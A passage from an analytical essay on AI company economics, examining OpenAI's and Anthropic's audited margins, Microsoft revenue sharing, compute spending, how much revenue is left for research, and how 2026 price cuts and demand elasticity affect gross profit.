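Free users should also reduce the margin less as OpenAI grows. PitchBook's $2.9 billion figure for free users was 22% of revenue in 2025, but the same amount would be 7% of revenue at the third-quarter pace of $40 billion a year. The number of users has hardly changed, averaging 905 million a week in the first quarter of 2026. Yet the margin in that quarter was below the 2025 average, so something else probably raised costs, such as longer answers or more expensive chips.

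### Microsoft's share of revenue

Microsoft is entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue from ChatGPT and from selling access to its models. According to the documents behind Zitron's earlier article, these payments were $493.8 million in 2024 and $865.9 million in the first nine months of 2025.

OpenAI cannot have counted all of its revenue-share payments to Microsoft as marketing, because Microsoft received only $527 million in that category in 2025. They are unlikely to be in research either. That leaves cost of revenue, unless OpenAI subtracts Microsoft's share before reporting revenue. If the fourth quarter's payment matched the third quarter's $411 million, the payments came to about $1.3 billion for the year. If they are in cost of revenue, the gross margin without them would have been 52%.

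The 52% margin excludes OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, as Sevilla and colleagues do, but a training budget has to start from 43%. The audited margin already subtracts Microsoft's share, so subtracting it again would count it twice. According to Sacra, the payments are now capped and will end in 2030, after which OpenAI will keep more of each sale.

The leaked payments from OpenAI to Microsoft are smaller than OpenAI's revenue implies. OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue, so the $865.9 million paid over nine months corresponds to $4.3 billion of revenue, which OpenAI had already earned in the first six months. The audited accounts have since confirmed revenue of $13.07 billion for the year, after Zitron questioned whether the reported figures were too high. Microsoft also owes OpenAI 20% of its sales of OpenAI's models, and the leaked amounts may be what remained after subtracting that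 debt. This probably explains only part of the gap, because the audited accounts show just $303 million going from Microsoft to OpenAI in 2025.

OpenAI also counts only its own share of some sales made through partners, according to Dina, which makes its gross margin look somewhat higher.

### Inference that customers never see

According to the same documents, OpenAI spent $8.67 billion on inference through Microsoft Azure in the first nine months of 2025, which is puzzling because its audited cost of revenue for the full year was lower. In 2024, it spent $3.77 billion on Azure inference, while its total cost of revenue was $2.65 billion. When Zitron published the figures in 2025, he took them as a sign that inference might be using up all of OpenAI's revenue.

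The audited accounts point to a different explanation. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, $0.53 billion under marketing and $0.04 billion under administration. Even if all $6.62 billion went to inference, at least $2 billion of the Azure inference must be in the remaining line, research and development, where OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion.

Most of this $2 billion was probably spent on internal inference, in which case OpenAI has classified it correctly. If it was spent on serving customers, the margin is overstated, and moving all of it into cost of revenue would lower the 2025 figure from 43% to 27%. The $2 billion is a rough number because the two sets of documents also give different figures for Microsoft's revenue share.

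### The compute margin and a missed forecast

OpenAI's compute margin, which covers only paying users, is much higher than its gross margin. Muppidi reports that it rose from about 35% in January 2024 to 52% at the end of that year and 70% in October 2025. In the last ten months or so of that period, the compute cost of serving paying users therefore fell from 48 cents to 30 cents per dollar of revenue from them.

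If the compute margin averaged 61% over 2025, halfway between 52% and 70%, serving paying users cost about $5.1 billion. That would leave $2.4 billion of the audited cost of revenue for all other costs, including free users, customer support and possibly Microsoft's share. The two margins are therefore compatible, and they differ mostly because they include different costs.

The Information reported that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 because cloud costs grew faster than revenue. The company had forecast 46% for 2025. In the audited accounts, the margin rose from 28% to 43%. Moving the cost of serving free users between expense lines could explain why the audited figure is ten points higher than the reported one in 2025, but not why it is twelve points lower in 2024, unless OpenAI changed its method between the two years. The audited figures are the safer guide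 to the trend because auditors have checked both years.

The forecast presumably used OpenAI's internal definition, so it should be compared with the 33% margin. Missing the forecast by 13 points on revenue of $13.07 billion meant about $1.7 billion less gross profit than planned, equal to 9% of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025.

### What sales left for research

Microsoft received 55% of the $19.18 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, and Zitron believes this part mostly paid for training. The rest went to salaries, stock and other suppliers, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it was divided. Sevilla and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 failed to earn back its development cost, had estimated OpenAI's research spending for the year at about $15 billion, so they may have slightly understated the shortfall.

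Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments and other internal work, and a minority for the final training runs of models it released. A forecaster who counted only the cost of those final runs would greatly underestimate how much money OpenAI needs.

OpenAI's accounts put an upper limit on σ, the share of revenue left for research compute. The table shows gross profit minus marketing and administration costs, in billions of dollars. For the first quarter, these overheads are total costs minus research costs and cost of revenue.

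| | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | 1.05 | 5.57 | 2.2 |
| Marketing and administration | 2.02 | 7.30 | 2.9 |
| Left for all research | −0.97 | −1.73 | −0.7 |
| As a share of revenue | −26% | −13% | −12% |

The true σ is even lower, because researchers' pay also has to be deducted. Outside funding, rather than sales, paid for all of OpenAI's research compute in these periods and some of its marketing. This is true regardless of where OpenAI books the cost of free users.

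OpenAI's marketing costs have been as much of a problem as its serving costs. They rose from 30% of revenue in 2024 to 44% in 2025, although Sevilla and colleagues expect a typical company's marketing costs to grow more slowly than its revenue. Administrative costs fell as a share of revenue, which offset much of the increase. Marketing and administration together were 55% of revenue in 2024, 56% in 2025 and 51% in the first quarter of 2026.

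OpenAI used $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter of 2026, much less than its $9.3 billion operating loss. Stock-based pay accounts for over $2.3 billion of the difference. Unpaid bills may account for some of the rest, as OpenAI already owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025. If about 30% of the stock-based pay went to marketing and administrative staff, the $0.7 billion shortfall in the table disappears in cash terms, but OpenAI would still have to pay its researchers' salaries before buying any chips for them.

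A much higher margin alone would not have paid for OpenAI's research and development in 2025. At 85%, gross profit would have been $11.1 billion, leaving $3.8 billion after marketing and administration, or a fifth of research and development spending. Revenue growth may help more. If overheads had stayed at their first-quarter level of $2.9 billion, the $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have left $1 billion for research even at a 39% margin. Overheads have probably grown since the first quarter, so the actual amount was likely smaller and may still have been negative.

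## What Anthropic's filings show

Anthropic came much closer than OpenAI to paying for its research out of revenue in 2026. Its revenue covered all its operating costs, including training, in the second quarter and was $567 million short of covering them in the third. The figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a US company files before selling shares to the public, and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which added third-quarter results a week later. Auditors have checked the annual accounts but not the 2026 quarterly figures.

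### Revenue and compute by quarter

Anthropic reports one expense for compute and infrastructure, which covers training, experiments and serving. Its compute efficiency ratio is revenue divided by this expense. The amounts in the table are in billions of dollars, and the last column is explained below.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute efficiency ratio | Lowest possible compute margin |
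|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.40 | −151% |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 0.57 | −76% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 0.68 | −48% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | about 2.4 | 0.84 | −19% |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | 1.40 | 28% |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | 2.08 | 52% |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.72 | 42% |

Sacra's *Anthropic* gives the compute expense for the third quarter of 2026 and for the first nine months of both years. Most of the other compute figures follow from growth rates and ratios. For example, Parekh reports that compute costs rose 300% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so they must have been about $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025, when revenue was $787 million according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*. That leaves $2.05 billion for the third quarter of 2025, which agrees with the 382% annual increase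 in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is less certain because it depends on press reports of Anthropic's spending for the whole year.

At the start of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue. That fell to 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 cents in the third. The ratio improved most between the first two quarters of 2026, when revenue rose 144% and compute costs only 64%. Anthropic orders most of its capacity more than a year ahead, so it could not have added chips as fast as customers arrived. In the third quarter, compute costs rose 77% and revenue 47%, as the company rented chips at short notice to catch up.

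### A lower limit on the margin

The ratio is not a gross margin, as Sacra points out, because the expense includes computing that never reaches a customer. But it does give a lower limit. Suppose every chip had been serving customers in the second quarter. Serving would have cost $5.56 billion, and the compute margin would have been:

**1 − 1 ÷ 2.08 = 52%**

Some of those chips were doing research, so serving cost less than $5.56 billion and the compute margin was higher than 52%. The lower limit for the third quarter is 42%. Both limits already account for free users, because the compute expense includes the chips that serve them. The gross margin could in principle be slightly below these limits, because it also subtracts customer support and other small delivery costs.

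The negative limits for 2025 don't show whether serving was profitable, because a company with excellent margins and a very large research programme could have the same ratio as one that lost money on every query. The fall from 52% to 42% also doesn't prove that margins got worse in the third quarter. The limit would also fall if margins held steady and the company used a larger share of its compute for research.

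*SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, by 许, reports on a discussion in which SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's "compute margin" at 41% and its inference gross margin at 85%. The term "compute margin" is confusing, but the 41% probably subtracts all compute costs, including research, since it is so close to the limits in the table.

### Where the 85% margin comes from

The 85% that Palazzolo put to skeptics is very likely Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026, because Anthropic's $2.4 billion cost of revenue gives the same result and SemiAnalysis uses the same number for inference. The figure excludes free users. It also covers a half-year, so it can't be used to divide up the second quarter's compute.

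Compute for the half-year cost $8.945 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If nearly all the cost of revenue was compute, serving paying customers took about 27% of that total. This is consistent with Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which puts the share for customers at less than a third.

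Downing's report also puts an upper limit on the cost of free users. If most of the compute went to research and development, less than $4.5 billion went to serving all users, free and paying. The gross margin including free users was therefore at least about 73%, unless Anthropic counts some free usage as research.

### What was left for research

The training share of revenue, σ, can be worked out without a full list of Anthropic's other costs. The operating result is what remains of σR after the company has paid for research compute, so:

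**σR = research compute + operating result**

The table applies this to the first half of 2026. The first column assumes that free users cost nothing to serve, and the second assumes that they cost as much as Downing's report allows.

| First half of 2026 | No free-user cost | Highest free-user cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin, free users included | 85% | 73% |
| Research compute | $6.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
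| Operating result | −$0.7 billion | −$0.7 billion |
| σ | 36% | 23% |
| σ without costs paid in shares | 50% | 37% |

On the ordinary accounts, sales paid for 85% to 89% of Anthropic's research compute. The last row is closer to the cash position because it uses the company's adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion, which excludes the cost of stock-based pay and donations made in shares. On that basis, sales paid for all the research compute and left some money over. OpenAI's 2025 sales left nothing for research, even before it paid its researchers.

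Anthropic's cash flow supports this. Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025. About $2.4 billion of Anthropic's income in 2026 was interest on cash and investments funded by investors. Operating cash flow also excludes equipment purchases, so some outside money may still have gone into research compute.

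These shares have two caveats. First, Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its nine-month revenue, or roughly $1.7–2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. At an 85% margin, losing all those customers would have more than doubled its operating loss for the period. Second, the margin depends on the research. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) notes that models released in the six months before September brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue.

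### The third-quarter loss

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of compute used under short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares, in an explanation quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

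The table shows the costs separately, in billions of dollars. The third and fourth rows are calculated from the adjusted operating margins of 19% and 15% in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

| | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 | +5.4 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 5.6 | 9.9 | +4.3 |
| Other costs | 3.8 | 4.6 | +0.7 |
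| Costs paid in shares | 1.2 | 3.1 | +1.9 |
| Operating result | 1.0 | −0.6 | −1.5 |

Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter. The charge used no cash and is unrelated to running models. Compute costs matter far more for a training budget, and they rose from 48% of revenue to 58%, while the other costs fell from about 33% to 27%, as Sevilla and colleagues would expect at a growing company.

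Short-term compute made up half of the quarter's compute bill. In the prospectus, Anthropic says this compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under multi-year contracts, but gives no price. If it cost 13% more, buying the same capacity at the multi-year price would have eliminated the operating loss. If it cost about 52% more, doing so would have returned the compute efficiency ratio to 2.08. A 52% premium is plausible, given how much short-notice rents rose during the shortage earlier in the year. Price cuts and discounts also lowered the ratio, but by much less.

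A temporarily reduced rate for computing may have made Anthropic's second quarter look better than it should. According to the newsletter Analytics Drift, SpaceX's prospectus shows that Anthropic paid less for SpaceX's Colossus data centre in May and June, before the full price of $1.25 billion a month began. Two months at the full price would have cost $2.5 billion, so a discount of about 39% would have been worth as much as Anthropic's second-quarter profit. But Anthropic was still moving onto the site in those months. If it paid less because it had fewer chips, the reduced rate does not distort the quarter's ratio.

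At the full price, the SpaceX contract costs $3.75 billion a quarter. It may account for most of the $5.0 billion of short-term compute, since SemiAnalysis lists SpaceX among the suppliers with which Anthropic has flexible agreements. Some of these agreements reportedly commit Anthropic for only 90 days. Anthropic pays more for these chips, but it can return them when demand is lower than expected, as it did with some of its rented chips in November.

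The operating loss does not show that a smaller share of revenue was available for research. Costs other than compute fell from 49% of revenue in the first half to 45% in the third quarter, including the donation charge. If the gross margin had stayed at 85%, σ would have risen from 36% to 40%, and the company would have made a loss only because it chose to spend more than 40% of revenue on research.

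The gross margin may have fallen below 85%, though. If Anthropic used all $5.0 billion of the short-term chips to serve customers, its gross margin was at most 71% and σ at most 25%. If the chips went to researchers, their high price reduced how much research the budget could buy but did not affect the gross margin. In practice a company moves chips between the two uses, so its accountants have to decide which use to charge for the expensive ones.

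Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with its own dedicated infrastructure, which Nolan says the company expects to be cheaper. This will make the compute efficiency ratio harder to compare over time. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a cloud service and recorded the expense as capacity became available. It now leases more equipment directly and treats the leases more like investments, spreading the costs over several years. Under US accounting rules, part of the payment on such a lease can count as interest, which is deducted after the operating result is calculated. Suppose a company with revenue of $200 spends $100 on cloud computing, then switches to leasing the same chips for $100, of which $15 counts as interest. Its ratio rises from 2.0 to about 2.35.

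### The lower margins reported for 2025

An 85% gross margin is a big increase from the 40% that Epoch AI gives for 2025, based on reports from The Information. Those reports imply that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute that year, including $2.7 billion on inference. The filings support the total, since they show $4.38 billion of compute expense for the first nine months of 2025. That leaves about $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter, which is plausible because it falls between the $2.05 billion of the third quarter and the $3.39 billion of the first quarter of 2026. The filings can't be used to check The Information's split between inference and training.

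If the division is right, each dollar of serving cost brought in $1.70 of revenue in 2025 and $6.79 in the first half of 2026, a fourfold increase. SemiAnalysis estimates a similar increase in Anthropic's revenue per megawatt of computing used for inference, from about $16 million to more than $60 million. It attributes the increase to newer chips, better serving software and more capable models.

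SemiAnalysis also puts the incremental gross margin, the margin on additional sales, at nearly 90%. The half-year figures imply a similar margin of about 92%, since Anthropic took in $14 billion more in the first half of 2026 than in an average half of 2025 and spent about $1 billion more on serving.

Part of the rise could come from a change in definition, if the 40% for 2025 included the cost of free users and the 85% does not. But even with the highest possible cost for free users, the margin in the first half of 2026 was about 73%, so most of the improvement must be real. The compute efficiency ratio leads to the same conclusion without any assumption about free users, since its lower limit for the second quarter, 52%, is well above 40%.

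Other margin figures published during 2026 are best treated as out of date. In June, Futurum Group put the gross margin at roughly 50%, rising to 77% by 2028. A 50% margin in the second quarter would have left Anthropic almost no compute for research. In August, 新浪网's *Anthropic单季营收115亿美元利润转正，毛利率超70%靠什么实现？* (2026) reported a rise from 38% to more than 70%. That margin may also be an early projection, because the article's second-quarter operating profit of $559 million matches the forecast Anthropic gave investors before the quarter ended.

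### Sales through cloud marketplaces

Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Lorica. Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis says that none of the five largest customers, who supply about a quarter of revenue, buys through Amazon's or Google's marketplace. The marketplaces account for 58% of the money customers owe Anthropic, more than their share of revenue, so the marketplaces seem to pay more slowly than direct buyers.

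Whether Anthropic should record the customer's full payment (gross booking) or only its own share (net booking) depends on who controls the service before the customer receives it. To judge control, accountants look at who is responsible for delivering the service and who sets the price. These tests can conflict for an AI model. A cloud company may run the model on its own chips and bill the customer, while the developer sets the price and is responsible for how well the model works.

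Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each of the three companies or earns through each. The effect on the margin is therefore uncertain, but an example shows how large it could be. Suppose Anthropic's $16.3 billion of revenue is the full amount customers paid, and the marketplaces kept 20% of their $7.8 billion, or about $1.6 billion. The table shows the first half of 2026 under three treatments of that fee, in billions of dollars.

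| Treatment of the fee | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross booking, fee counted as marketing | 16.3 | 2.4 | 13.9 | 85% |
| Gross booking, fee counted as cost of revenue | 16.3 | 4.0 | 12.3 | 76% |
| Net booking | 14.7 | 2.4 | 12.3 | 84% |

Switching between gross and net booking barely changes the margin here, because serving is a small part of revenue. Where the company records the fee affects the margin much more. The money left after serving and fees is $12.3 billion in every row, so σR is also the same. Net booking would lower the half-year compute efficiency ratio from 1.82 to 1.65, because it reduces revenue but not compute.

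The reported cost of revenue probably does not already include a fee of this size. If it did, only about $0.8 billion of the $2.4 billion would be left for serving, and serving the models would cost Anthropic 5% of what customers paid.

Net booking could also inflate Anthropic's gross margin if the cloud companies pay for the chips, because Anthropic would then record its share of a sale with almost no serving cost against it. In the extreme case where all marketplace sales worked this way, the whole $2.4 billion of costs would come from the $8.5 billion of direct sales, and the gross margin on those sales would be 72%. That would still be far above OpenAI's 39% in the first quarter, but it would be a better measure of what Anthropic keeps when it serves a customer on chips it pays for itself.

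## What falling prices do to gross profit

OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI by as much as 80% on one model. A price cut doesn't always leave less money for training, because serving costs may have fallen just as fast, or the lower price may bring in enough extra business to offset the cut. The effect also depends on which price is falling. The price of a given level of ability has dropped quickly for years, while the price of using the best model has often gone up.

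### The price of an ability and the price of the best model

In 2025, Epoch AI measured how the price of reaching particular scores on six benchmarks changed over three years. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls all came in the most recent year, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

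Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell more slowly, by roughly five- to tenfold a year. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price available between April 2024 and November 2025. This cost includes the extra tokens that newer models use for long reasoning, which a price per token doesn't reflect.

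The table shows how many times cheaper it became each year to use a model that reaches a given score, with 90% confidence intervals. It covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) |
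| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models |

The software estimate is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. More recently, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) put the cost per task of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in that family, at about 6% of what comparable models cost a year earlier. That is a 17-fold fall, though OpenAI chose the comparison.

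Running the best available model, by contrast, became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year on the same three benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues explain this with an example in which inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress came with higher spending per question.

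Prices per token show a similar split. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models, but finds no clear trend for flagship models. Some flagship prices have risen. According to Tunguz's *There’s not enough AI*, Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, and the price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations.

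As AI prices have fallen, customers have mostly moved to better models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. The price there of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price users paid in 2025 stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens.

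This pattern is good for margins. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at almost the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and users moved from each Sonnet model to the next. If a company cuts the cost of serving its models between versions and leaves the price the same, it keeps the whole saving. Its customers pay the same for a better product, which a benchmark study will record as a steep fall in price.

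### How much of the fall came out of margins

Prices can fall because costs fall or because sellers accept a smaller markup. Gundlach and colleagues try to separate the two by looking at open-weight models, which should sell for little more than they cost to run. On the science questions, the 5.3-fold annual fall splits into three parts:

**5.3 ≈ 1.4 (cheaper chips) × 3.2 (better algorithms) × 1.15 (competition)**

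The last factor is the price fall for all models divided by the price fall for open models. A company with a gross margin of 60% charges 2.5 times its cost. If its price fell by an extra factor of 1.15 relative to its cost over a year, it would then charge about 2.2 times its cost, a margin of 54%. For the mathematics questions, the factor is 2.5, which would reduce the margin to zero in one year.

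The confidence intervals for open models and all models overlap heavily, so neither factor is reliable. The factors also describe a fixed level of ability as it ages, but a company that keeps releasing better models starts again with a new markup with each release. Still, chips and algorithms seem to explain most of the fall in price on the science questions and more than half of it on the mathematics questions.

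Some of the savings on serving costs come from spending more on training. A developer can use distillation or longer training to get the same ability from a smaller model that is cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. This raises the developer's gross margin, but it also raises the training budget it needs.

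### Price, cost and volume

Let p be the price of a million tokens, c the cost of serving them, and q the number of millions sold:

**gross profit = (p − c) × q**

Suppose price and cost both fall to a fraction λ of their old level, so that λ is 0.5 if they halve. If the price elasticity of demand is ε at every price, the quantity sold is multiplied by λ<sup>−ε</sup>. The profit on each token is multiplied by λ, so:

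**new gross profit = λ<sup>1−ε</sup> × old gross profit**

Because λ is less than 1, gross profit grows only if ε is greater than 1. The table shows the change for several values.

| Price and cost fall by | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.8 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −29% | −13% | 0 | +41% |
| 80% | −55% | −28% | 0 | +124% |
| 90% | −68% | −37% | 0 | +216% |

The gross margin is the same in every cell because price and cost fall by the same percentage. A company could report a 60% margin every year while the gross profit available for training fell by half. In the training identity, m would stay constant and R would fall.

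If the price falls and the cost doesn't, the margin shrinks. At a 60% margin, a company that charges $1 spends 40 cents on serving and keeps 60. After a 20% price cut, it charges 80 cents and keeps 40, so its margin is 50% and it has to sell 1.5 times as much to earn the same gross profit. In general, if the original margin is m and the price falls by a fraction d, volume has to be m/(m − d) times as large to keep gross profit the same.

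| Margin before a 20% cut | Margin after | Extra volume needed | Elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 100% | 3.1 |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 1.8 |
| 85% | 81% | 31% | 1.2 |

For very small price cuts, the elasticity needed to keep gross profit from falling is 1/m, where m is the gross margin. A company with a high margin can therefore cut prices with less harm to its gross profit than one with a low margin, even if both have the same customers. Anthropic, at 85%, is in a much better position to cut prices than OpenAI was at 43%, because it needs an elasticity of about 1.2 rather than 2.3.

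A company can also lower its price by the same dollar amount as its cost, rather than by the same percentage. If the cost of serving a million tokens halves from 40 cents to 20 and the company lowers its price from $1 to 80 cents, it still keeps 60 cents per million tokens. Its margin rises from 60% to 75%, and any extra sales add to gross profit, however low the elasticity.

Serving more volume also takes more chips. The company in the 60% row needs 50% more chips for its customers just to earn the same gross profit as before, and if capacity is short, it has to take the extra chips from research.

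### How strongly demand responds to price

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from open-weight models on OpenRouter, where several hosts sell the same model at different prices. They compared each host's daily token sales with its price, using 32,539 observations. The estimate was 0.55 before they accounted for differences between models and 1.08 when they compared hosts of the same model. It was 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, when they also accounted for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity.

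An elasticity of 1.11 would mean that falling prices slightly increase gross profit, but the estimate is almost certainly too high for the market as a whole. Much of a cheaper host's gain comes from other hosts of the same model. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so the estimate partly measures the software's routing. Demirer and colleagues conclude that cheaper tokens are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run.

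Lisk (2026) used 27 weeks of OpenRouter data on open and closed models and found an average elasticity of about 0.78 for a single product. This figure also includes customers who switch between products, so the elasticity for the whole market should be lower. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, reports that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That is the weakest of the three estimates because it compares different models, and better models cost more and attract more users, which hides much of the effect of price.

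Lisk's estimate implies that a company with an elasticity of 0.78 could raise its price by 10%, lose about 7% of its volume, and end up with more revenue and lower costs. Companies that could do this would normally keep raising prices until the elasticity was above 1. Either the estimate is too low, or AI companies are holding prices down because they expect customers to respond much more over several years than over several weeks.

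The second explanation is plausible, because a business may need a year to build a product around a newly affordable model. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), OpenRouter's volume grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. The average price paid per token hardly changed in 2025, so most of that growth must have come from better models, new uses and OpenRouter's own popularity rather than from lower prices.

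Growth of this kind can easily outweigh a low elasticity. Suppose price and cost both fall by 90% in a year and ε is 0.8. Without this growth, gross profit would drop by 37%. If customers would have bought three times as much even at the old price, gross profit rises by 89% instead. Training budgets are at risk in a year when prices keep falling but this growth stops.

### OpenAI's cuts to GPT-5.6

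OpenAI lowered the prices of two GPT-5.6 models on 30 July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that the cuts came three weeks after launch and that cheap Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. Such early cuts used to be rare. In Demirer and colleagues' data, less than 1% of closed models' prices, weighted by use, changed in a given week.

Three weeks later, OpenAI cut the price of Sol, then its flagship. The table gives prices per million input and output tokens. The launch prices are those Willison quotes. The later Sol price comes from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), which describes it as a promotion that lasts until at least 21 November.

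| Model | At launch | After the cut | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | 80% |
| Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | 20% |
| Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 | 20% / 33% |

OpenAI presented its July price cuts as savings passed on to customers. Sol had rewritten some of the software that runs on the chips, which helped cut the cost of serving by 20%, and had run experiments that raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. If these gains are separate and apply to all three models, serving costs fell by about 30%.

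A saving of that size would cover the price cut to Terra. If Terra's margin was 60% at launch, it would have risen to 65%. The saving would also roughly cover the price cut to Sol, which is about 26% for a customer who sends eight input tokens for every output token. Sol's cut is well above Rolfes's 15% threshold for a price war, but OpenAI's margin on Sol may hardly have changed.

With Luna, by contrast, an 80% price cut and a 30% cost saving would leave OpenAI losing money unless its margin at launch was above 71%. To have a 50% margin after the cut, it would have needed an 86% margin at launch. OpenAI may have found savings on Luna that it didn't describe. Otherwise, it gave up most of its profit on each token in the hope of selling many more.

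### What happened to volume

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports how customers responded to lower prices. The Jevons paradox is the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total use. OpenRouter's customers got a further 50% off Luna and Terra from 27 July to 14 August. Once OpenAI's own cuts took effect, they paid 90% less than the launch price for Luna and 60% less for Terra.

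Daily use of Luna rose to 13.8 times its earlier level and use of Terra to 5.6 times, while use of Sol, which stayed at full price, rose 11%. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures and leave out the first three days, when the discounts were smaller.

| Model | Price as a share of launch price | Tokens | Customers' spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% | × 13.8 | × 1.4 | 1.1 |
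| Terra | 40% | × 5.6 | × 2.2 | 1.9 |

Customers spent more on both models after the price fell, but OpenAI's gross profit did not necessarily rise, because it also had to serve more tokens. If OpenAI bore the full discount and its serving cost per token was 30% lower than at launch, gross profit rose on Terra if the launch margin was above about 58%, and on Luna only if it was above 96%.

The elasticities also overstate how much demand for AI in general responds to price. OpenAI had launched the models on 9 July, so use would have grown quickly even without the discount. The prices of Luna and Terra doubled after OpenRouter's discount ended on 14 August, yet average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discount. Lower prices can't have caused that increase, so either new customers were still adopting the models, or customers who had tried them during the discount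 were using them more.

About three quarters of the market share that Luna and Terra gained came from other companies' models, and most of the rest came from other OpenAI models. This is good for OpenAI, whose share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, but a customer who moves from a rival's model to a much cheaper one reduces the industry's total gross profit. A takeoff forecast that depends on the industry's total training compute should therefore use the elasticity of the whole market, which appears from the OpenRouter figures to be much lower than 1.1 or 1.9.

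The July cuts also cost OpenAI money on subscriptions, which OpenRouter's data doesn't cover. Subscribers to ChatGPT's work tools and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, pay a fixed fee for a set amount of credit. Luna and Terra now use less of that credit per token, so subscribers can use more tokens for the same fee. OpenAI has to serve the extra tokens, and gains revenue only from people who subscribe or stay because of the better deal.

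OpenAI's total revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter, to $10 billion, so the price cuts didn't stop it growing. It is much harder to tell whether they helped. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said revenue from businesses grew 32% from June to July. Nearly all of that growth came before the cuts.

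### What businesses paid in the summer of 2026

Ramp, a company that manages business spending, tracks what its American customers pay for AI. Their average price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in early September, a drop of 41%. From the start of August, the average price fell 38% for OpenAI, to 48 cents, and 22% for Anthropic, to 90 cents.

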